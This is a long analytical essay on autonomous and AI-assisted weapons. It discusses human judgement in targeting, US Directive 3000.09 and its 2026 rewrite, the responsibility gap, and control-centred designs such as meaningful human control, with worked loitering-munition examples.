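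In practice the two camps often agree. Both would let a commander use a weapon that chooses its own target, provided the commander can foresee what it will do. They differ over how much foresight is enough, and the Israeli Harpy NG is a good test. People assign this drone an area, where it circles for up to nine hours and attacks enemy radars. An enemy military radar will almost certainly still be a military objective by then, but it is much less certain whether civilians will be next to it. The commander can therefore judge distinction at launch more easily than proportionality. Both judgements would be harder for a drone that hunts for lorries borrowed by soldiers, because fleeing civilians drive similar lorries.

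Jensen's standard is easier to apply to distinction than to proportionality. Investigators can often establish afterwards whether a lorry was carrying soldiers, so they can compare a machine's mistakes with a person's. They have no comparable way to check whether civilian harm was "excessive". The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, sees the same problem in training. A system would need precise labels to learn from, and the law's deliberately open wording makes these almost impossible to provide. A machine could learn to imitate the decisions of experienced commanders, but this would reproduce their judgement without showing that it was right.

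The duty to choose the least harmful means complicates both positions. The ICRC argues that if a slower weapon would have let someone intervene, an attacker cannot excuse civilian deaths by saying that an autonomous weapon was too fast to stop. By the same logic, the duty would favour an autonomous weapon that would predictably kill fewer civilians than a manual one.

### A Ranger's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) argues from experience that people should keep making the decision to use lethal force. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong position and two Rangers were wounded,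 one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he thinks they structurally cannot replace people in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from the child's behaviour and the context. Software compares pixels with statistical patterns, which he argues is computation rather than judgement.

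Ramos's own case is awkward evidence for this. The decision-maker was trained, had air support and several sources of information, and still got it wrong. Ramos grants that the outcome might have been different if software had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. The mistake was mainly about the facts. The decision-maker mistook his own soldiers for somebody else, and did not misjudge how bad it would be to shoot them. In the economists' terms, the prediction failed, and machines are supposed to help with prediction.

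Finding out how well software can tell a child at play from one planting a bomb requires comparing people and machines on the same scenes. The way the software processes an image does not establish this, and neither does one firefight in which no such machine was used. Heller (2023) objects more generally that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Ramos's account of exhaustion, smoke and uneasy squad leaders helps correct that picture.

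The story better supports the narrower claim that Ramos could explain what he had believed and why, and could answer for it. He also wants machines to inform the decision, which fits his concession about sensor data. But if the software's warnings had been good enough to justify overruling his snipers, he would have needed a way to know when to believe the software.

### A simulated proportionality assessment

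Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to model a person and a software agent assessing proportionality together. In their scenario, a cyberattack would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour so that crewed aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

The model tracks six quantities: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust in the AI, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. Each changes according to an equation. For authority, U, the equation is

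dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ,

where T is trust, S is shared awareness and σ is uncertainty about the environment. The researchers set trust at 0.40, awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. Authority therefore starts to rise at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, since awareness and uncertainty happen to cancel out.

For the first half hour, expertise, competence and trust improve, and the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Trust then collapses, the model removes the AI's authority, and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools treat this as failing the legal test, so the team must delay, replan or abort.

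No people took part in the simulation. "Human expertise" is a number in the model, and the researchers chose its starting value of 0.50, along with the other starting values and weights. Such a model can show what follows from its assumptions, and may help designers notice feedback they had overlooked, such as a loss of trust that cuts the AI's authority faster than the staff can adapt. It cannot show that real teams behave this way or that software improves their legal judgement. The model reduces autonomy under uncertainty because the equation above makes it do so, but Maathuis and Cools count this as a success.

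The score is also a poor match for the legal rule. In the model, the anticipated military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so it falls when the staff stop trusting their software. In law, the advantage comes from getting the aircraft through, no matter who did the planning. The rule also concerns what commanders expect when they launch an attack, so the share of a planning hour with a positive score has no legal meaning. A more useful study would give officers the same cases with and without software, and compare their decisions and reasons.

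### The responsibility gap

If a machine's choice leads to an unlawful killing, it may be unclear who should be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and operators cannot fully predict what it will do. It seems unfair to blame them for what they could not predict or control, and the machine cannot be held responsible either.

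Robert Sparrow applied the argument in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that the programmers may have warned about the system's limits, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

One reply is that responsibility in war has never rested only with whoever fires the weapon. Jensen discusses a case from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof of a fighter pilot sent to bomb a position that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. The pilot carries out a decision that many people contributed to. Those who order an autonomous weapon into battle are likewise among "those who plan or decide".

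Another reply is that a commander who activates a system without being able to foresee its effects has already done something wrong, which the ICRC compares to blind firing. This deals with Matthias's unpredictable machine fairly well. If the commander had good reason to rely on the system and it failed anyway, the death may be an accident, like one caused by a faulty shell, and there may be no one to blame.

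The case is harder when several people were each a little careless. For example, the developers might have tested the system on too few kinds of vehicle, the commander might have only skimmed the test report, and the operator might have had ten seconds to decide. A war crimes prosecution generally has to prove intent or knowledge, and sometimes recklessness, so it might fail against all of them. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility diverge, and this is a plausible example. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), states agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained", but that principle does not identify which of these people should be held responsible.

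In practice, blame may fall on the human operator closest to the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the technological system is protected at the operator's expense. In two of her examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, much of the blame fell on operators and pilots whose automated systems had given them confusing information.

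The officer with eight radar tracks and time to review four is in this position. If the ship shoots down the friendly aircraft, an inquiry will find that the officer had a veto and did not use it. The people who chose the veto default and the 60-second limit had more influence over the outcome but were not present. The gap and the crumple zone can therefore occur together, with the designers bearing too little responsibility and the operator too much. *Conscientious Centaurs* warns that people enmeshed with machines in this way may also suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

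### Ninety seconds at 0247

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a targeting recommendation from an ally's AI model. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the intelligence behind it. The model's confidence is 0.94, the commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply, but published Australian doctrine does not yet explain how to apply them to such a recommendation, and the article discusses what the commander should do until it does.

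The article proposes three reforms. One would have Defence publish a standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. The categories it lists give 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations, and none has a standard yet. Another would have Defence repeat its legal review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. Article 36 of the 1977 treaty already requires states to review new weapons, and the ICRC thinks they must review an autonomous weapon again if learning changes how it selects targets. The Australian proposal would extend repeat reviews to software that only advises.

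The third reform is to teach officers about AI-derived targeting and command responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and to act on those that occur. These articles are hard to apply to software, because a model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach. But they do cover a commander who knows that staff are unlawfully approving the model's targets and does nothing.

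The Cove also offers five draft procedures for units to adapt:

| Procedure | What people would do |
|---|---|
| **Call-and-response** | The operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each |
| **Bias flag** | Staff mark a target if the model is new or its data are suspect, which triggers more documentation but does not stop the strike |
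| **Second pair of eyes** | Another officer must approve strikes above a set risk |
| **Legal script** | The legal officer asks five set questions before the commander authorises the strike |
| **After-action review** | The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks made, and passes the record up |

The legal script is the most useful of these for judgement. Its first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence that the unit holds independently of the AI, so someone has to look beyond the score. Another is what the legal officer would want to know given ten more seconds. But covering five questions in thirty seconds leaves only six seconds to ask and answer each. If the unit has no independent evidence, the honest response may be to refuse, which commanders can do, according to the article.

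Call-and-response is more likely to become rote. A commander can repeat "0.94" without knowing whether it is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, that the launcher is hostile or that the right person is inside. None of these is the probability that the strike is lawful. The article recognises that staff may follow a procedure without thinking clearly, but it reports no trials of its drafts.

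A second officer helps most if they have evidence that the first one lacks. Ramos already had evidence from snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts, and all of it pointed to the wrong place.

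## What do military policies say about human judgement?

The law of war gives duties to people, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know about a strike that software helped to choose. Defence ministries have written policies to fill that gap. The United States published the first one on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 as *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). On the day of the reissue, the department's article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core of the policy had not changed.

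The core requirement applies to designers, who must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It specifies who must be able to judge, and about what, but not when they must do so or how much judgement is appropriate. It also covers only what a design allows. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, but nothing in the directive requires a fresh judgement before each engagement.

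### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive applies from design to use, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters because only autonomous ones face extra review. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. So a missile that a crew fires at four tanks beside a bridge is semi-autonomous, but the same missile would be autonomous if the crew sent it to find any tank of that model in the valley. Homing missiles that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it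 likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. If the crew aims or times the launch carelessly, a semi-autonomous missile could carry out an autonomous attack.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version omits "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

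### Testing, senior review and exemptions

Every weapon under the directive must go through realistic tests. These should give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The department accepts some risk, since it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

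Unless they are exempt, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before entry into service. Before development, the officials check that the design gives people what they need to exercise appropriate judgement. Before the weapon enters service, its developers must demonstrate that the controls, doctrine and training allow this. If the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, the weapon must go through the reviews again. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent military need.

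Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous defences that protect crewed platforms or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- supervised autonomous defences that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and that target only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

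The ship on which one officer can veto engagements across eight radar tracks would probably qualify under the exemption for crewed platforms. A defence counts as supervised if its operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The officer can stop any engagement but has time to review only four tracks, so whether this defence counts as supervised depends on whether operators must also be able to tell when to step in. If exempt, the ship's design would still have to allow appropriate judgement, but no senior official outside the ordinary acquisition process would have to check that it did.

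In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) defends the exemption, arguing that such defences have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. The record counts in their favour, but the exemption removes a check from some of the cases where people have the least time to think.

### Why nobody has to be in the loop

Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes that it deliberately leaves out the phrase "human in the loop". He reads the policy as requiring a human to make an informed decision before the use of force and to be accountable for it. That decision can come well before the machine picks a target.

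The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator may switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle. The human judgement is then the commander's decision to allow this and the operator's decision to flip the switch. Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft when the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. In a harder case, a commander sends out armed drones authorised to attack enemy bombers, and the drones launch their missiles once they have identified one. No operator decides about any particular bomber, so the only human judgement is the commander's decision to authorise the mission.

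Horowitz counts all of these as human judgement. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which could meet many different situations and targets, and about weapons that would determine on their own whether a person is a combatant. His rule of thumb is that autonomy suits "cleaner" battlefields. The US government's position is similarly permissive. The United States (2020) commented on guiding principles for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and listed ways of using autonomy, including engaging targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

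Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, though the statement could be loosely true because a person always approves the mission. Horowitz thinks people keep confusing approval of a mission with approval of a shot, and he wants the department to talk about human responsibility instead. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, for which the 2022 US nuclear policy did promise a human in the loop. The confusion matters because a senator who hears "always in the loop" could reasonably conclude that someone approves each strike.

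### The dispute over "appropriate"

US diplomats have explained at the Geneva talks what they mean by an "appropriate" level of human judgement. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded in 2016 that the US delegation rejected a "one size fits all" standard for human control and wanted "flexible policy standards". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the same talks, says the key issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that the appropriate level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations, and even between functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that judgement here means involvement in deciding how, when,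 where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

The Phalanx shows why the department wanted this freedom. If a person had to approve every engagement, sailors could not use the gun's automatic mode against a salvo of missiles, and some might die. But a rule loose enough to permit that mode would be far too loose for a tank in a town. Horowitz adds that the US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many guided weapons already in service receive, let alone unguided ones.

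Critics reply that no one could fail to meet a standard this flexible. Reaching Critical Will complained in 2016 that it was unclear how much judgement the United States thought an individual attack needed. Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase still had no clear definition.

The objection is too strong if applied to the whole directive. A drone would fail the directive if it strayed outside its assigned area or if trained operators could not understand its controls. It is much harder to say what would fail the requirement for appropriate judgement. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine's performance, but nobody is responsible for setting a minimum for the human part. Horowitz describes the senior review as a simple checklist, drawn from existing rules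 that any weapon should be able to meet. He means to reassure officers who fear bureaucracy, but his description also supports the suspicion that the judgement clause adds little.

Outsiders cannot easily test that suspicion. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know whether any weapon has ever failed a review. Congress receives more information because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department must notify the defence committees of changes to the directive and of any waivers, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

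The standard could be useful even though it is vague. The proportionality rule sets no numerical threshold either, and civil courts apply a standard of "reasonable" care. But courts publish their decisions, and over time people learn from them what counts as reasonable. The Pentagon publishes nothing comparable from its reviews.

The department could also let the standard vary between weapons but fix it for each one. Reviewers might decide, for example, that a ship's defences may engage aircraft only if an officer has had 15 seconds to review each track. The ship with eight tracks and 60 seconds would then fail to meet the standard in veto mode, and the navy would have to add a second officer or hold fire on the unreviewed tracks. The present directive allows reviewers to set such conditions but doesn't require them to.

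Reviewers must check that weapons using AI are consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, parts of which are also unfinished. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that congressional auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. As of February 2026, the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts.

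### Software that only gives advice

The directive is much less useful when a person acts on advice from software that is not part of a weapon. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that use software to identify targets, prioritise them or point them out to an operator. The department therefore has to test the threat software under the directive if it belongs to the ship's missile system. If a headquarters ashore runs the same software and radios the result to the captain, the directive probably doesn't cover it, although the captain is relying on the same 90 per cent figure. This is uncertain because the department defines a weapon system broadly, to include related equipment and services.

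*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, whether inside a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper argues that the current wording already describes such software, but people still read it as referring to drones and missiles.

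This would cover software that directs a whole force by itself, but it would not clearly cover software that recommends a target and waits for approval, even though an officer may approve the recommendation in seconds. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much wider test than its own definition. Even then, advisory software would presumably be subject only to the testing and interface rules, since semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions and sees the main problem as a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

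### The 2026 rewrite

These proposals were written with a deadline in mind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it annually. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. That policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for their use. The memorandum does not contain the word "judgment", so the department could keep its old phrase but was not told to.

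Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the timetable. He asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that begin with a targeting recommendation, and questioned whether the department had done enough analysis (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. On 13 August the department, which now uses the name Department of War, still showed the January 2023 version in its official list, *DoW Directives*, and no replacement appears to have become public by early December.

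A dispute with the AI company Anthropic had already raised the question of who may insist on a human decision. In January 2026 Hegseth required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang writes that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive measures against it. The Cove reports that the government ended its contract with Anthropic in February. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in March, and in April an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay.

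The company's condition on autonomous weapons was stricter than government policy, because Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. In favor of the company's position, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a contract term can be more definite than the directive's word "appropriate". The June memorandum took the government's side. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval.

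On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise such judgement. This would extend the requirement to some software that the directive does not cover. Like the directive, the bill does not define the phrase.

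Liang describes how the bill would make the requirement for human judgement more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, permit manual control if something fails, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records would be especially useful for examining judgement, because investigators could compare the data the software had with what the officer saw. Most of the other requirements concern control. Read literally, the requirement for a way to intervene might rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can override after launch. Horowitz nonetheless told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law putting people at the centre of decisions to use force.

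The bill would also write the senior reviews into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. Congress usually doesn't finish the defence bill until December, so the final wording may still change.

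Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Hegseth announced the command in September. Under the memo, dated 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

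The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and it does not mention human judgement. But under the 2023 directive, the heads of such commands must use autonomous weapons only in ways the department has tested and approved. They also may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without a senior review. The rewrite of the directive will determine whether those limits apply to the new commander.

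### How other policies compare

US allies also use the word "appropriate", but apply it to different things. Britain's November 2024 rule on AI in defence, as quoted by The Cove, requires "appropriate human oversight". An earlier British policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The United States rejects the term "meaningful human control", but Britain qualifies it much as the United States would. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. This wording closely follows a principle that the US defence department adopted in 2020 for all its uses of AI, including advisory software as well as weapons. The principle concerns responsible conduct in general and does not identify a decision that someone must make before an attack.

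Australia's AI policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful, its use to follow a set of values, and controls to be proportionate to the risk. It repeats the treaty duty to review new weapons but, like Australian doctrine, sets no standard for acting on a machine's recommendation. The Cove warns that Australians serving beside allies therefore work to whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting software. An Australian commander using that software is still accountable under Australian law, even though the software was designed around a different policy.

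| Policy | Who must judge | About what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Before force is used, possibly before anyone knows the target |
| **United Kingdom** | People, with the role depending on context | AI systems, including weapons | Depends on context |
| **NATO** | People responsible for the AI | Any military use of AI | Not specified |
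| **Australia** | Legal reviewers, and commanders under general law | Whether a weapon is lawful, and whether a strike is | At acquisition, with no AI-specific standard for the strike |
| **China (2018)** | Not specified | Use of fully autonomous weapons | Not specified |

China has focused on which weapons to ban. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a campaign group, reported that the Chinese delegation in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. US policy bans no such weapons, but the ban China supported would be narrow. In a position paper for the same meeting, China described fully autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. A drone with a working abort command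 would not fit the description, even if nobody had thought about its targets.

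## How do control-centred designs differ?

Control-centred designs focus on whether people can steer and stop a system, and on the limits within which it may act. An abort command is a simple example. Judgement-centred designs focus on whether a person made an informed decision to use force, at whatever stage they made it. Directive 3000.09 emphasises judgement more, although some of its rules concern control. Campaigners and many of the governments negotiating in Geneva started from control.

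### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. British ministers had promised that people would always control the country's weapons, and the group wanted them to explain how much control they meant. It asked for meaningful control over each attack. In a memo for diplomats that November, it listed the requirements. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. Someone must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and launch the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

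Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the reasoning in 2016. Most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control, but someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, adds very little. The word "meaningful" refers to what is missing in that case. An officer who came on watch a minute ago would fail Article 36's test for lack of information, however well the cancel button worked. So this standard already requires a good deal of judgement. It differs from US policy mainly because it applies to each attack, whereas the Pentagon may accept one decision about a whole mission.

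Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers then at Delft, tried to define the idea more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process extend beyond one person's head to include machines, operators and designers, and set two conditions:

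- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its conduct leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The test for tracking is whether the system behaves differently when a fact that ought to matter changes. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy rocket launchers but would call off the strike if a bus stopped beside one. If the drone attacks anyway, it isn't tracking the commander's reasons. The system could track them through an operator who watches the video and aborts, or through software that recognises the bus and holds off. Tracking therefore doesn't require a person to be able to abort the strike. Tracing is meant to close the responsibility gap. It would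 rule out handing the drone to an officer who had never learned that its software ignores buses.

Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. A commander might think that destroying the launcher justifies killing a busload of civilians, and a drone that acted on this view would be tracking a bad reason. The two philosophers avoid this by referring to the *relevant* reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. They also give no threshold for how responsive a system has to be to those reasons.

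In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose something closer to a rule. They use a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the strictest level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the next three, the person chooses from the software's suggestions, approves its choice, or has a limited time to veto it. At the lowest level, the machine selects and attacks alone. The required level depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. At every level, people must be able to stop a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack, be held legally responsible for the result, and make the moral decisions.

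Control-centred designs set a strict default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. A ship's defences against missiles could qualify for the veto level, while a drone hunting launchers in a valley would need closer control unless states agreed otherwise. The American term "appropriate" also allows the human role to vary, but it sets no default. The default may matter more than the number of levels because it determines who must make the case when a new weapon is introduced.

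### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the attack

Designers can get more practical guidance from Puscas's three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, limits on where and when people use it, and intervention during use. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed these for years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft at the end of 2025, contained all three. It called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. Under the draft, weapons should also not be able to change their mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate them in time or the weapons should disable themselves.

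Intervention during use is the only limit that needs a communications link, but somebody has to set the others well before the attack. A limit on the number of attacks can prevent a mistake from being repeated. If a drone with four missiles mistakes a type of farm lorry for a launcher, it could destroy four lorries before anyone notices. If the drone needs new authorisation after its first attack, a person has a chance to see the wreck and stop further attacks.

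In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks that September, the ICRC's delegate said the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Gunners, for example, cannot steer a shell in flight, but they choose where it lands and know roughly how far the fragments will travel. When a weapon finds its own target, the user no longer chooses exactly where to strike, so limits on area, time and target type have to provide much of the control over its effects.

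In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These objects remain military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers at significant risk.

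### One mission, two designs

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a brigade expects rocket launchers to fire from a nearby valley before dawn. At 22:00 its staff study 24 square kilometres of the valley and find no civilians near the launchers. They plan to send one munition at 02:00. The table shows the order for this mission under a pure form of each design, which few real policies would adopt.

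| | Judgement-centred order | Control-centred order |
|---|---|---|
| **Target choice** | One type of launcher, because the commander judges that stopping the barrage justifies the expected risk to civilians | One type of launcher, because the software can attack nothing else |
| **Area** | The 24 square kilometres that the staff studied | The same area, as a boundary the munition cannot cross |
| **Duration** | Until 03:00, when the commander will no longer trust the 22:00 information | Until 03:00, when the munition disarms itself |
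| **Communications** | Staff can reach the commander with news until launch, and need no link to the munition afterwards | A live video link throughout, and the munition turns back if it loses the link |
| **Right to abort** | The commander can cancel until launch | An operator can abort until ten seconds before impact |
| **Record kept** | What the commander knew and expected, and why they approved the mission | The flight path, video, state of the link and every command |

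The two orders set the same target type, area and duration. The commander needs these limits to foresee what the attack might do, and a control-centred designer needs them to restrict what the munition can do. This overlap helps explain why governments that disagree about the principle can often accept the same list of precautions.

If the enemy is jamming the valley, the control-centred order forbids the mission. The munition would lose its link and turn back, so launching it would be pointless. The judgement-centred order permits the launch if the commander knows about the jamming and still thinks the attack is justified.

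Now suppose the link works perfectly but nobody has looked at the valley. The brigade launches a munition every night at 02:00 under an order from the previous week, and an operator watches the video. This satisfies the control-centred order as written but not the judgement-centred one, because no one has considered whether there is any reason to attack tonight or who might be living in the valley. Article 36's broader idea of control would also forbid this mission, since it requires information about the target area.

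Either order can also become a formality. A commander might sign forty approvals in an evening, pasting the same paragraph of reasons into each, so that the record showed forty judgements when the commander had hardly exercised any. Under the control-centred order, an operator might have a working abort button but rarely know when to press it, because there are twelve video feeds to watch or the picture is too coarse to tell a child from a soldier.

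Inspectors could look for failures of both judgement and control. To assess judgement, they could check how often commanders refuse or change a mission, and whether their stated reasons vary with the mission. A commander who never refuses may just have a very good staff, so a lack of refusals would be a warning sign, not proof. Control is easier to test, because trainers could add a bus to some simulated flights without telling the operators which, and count how many abort in time.

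### Machine speed and old information

Many diplomats doubt that people can control a weapon in action at all. Singapore's delegate said that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. These are good arguments against requiring a working abort command at every moment, but much weaker ones against limits set beforehand, which don't depend on anyone's reactions. Norway replied that people need only be able to apply a judgement to the weapon when the law requires them to make one.

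The speed required also varies between missions. A ship's defences must react as fast as an incoming missile demands, whereas a munition that circles for an hour can usually wait thirty seconds for an operator's decision. An armed force that claims it had no time for control should therefore have to show that the time pressure came from the enemy and not from its own choice of weapon.

In judgement-centred designs, by contrast, a careful decision can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, a weakness Norway also raised. The treaty duty to take constant care may require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a decision before launch is not always enough.

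The size of the problem depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that civilians move in beside the launcher and stay. The chance that they are there at 02:00, four hours after the staff checked, is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5 per cent.

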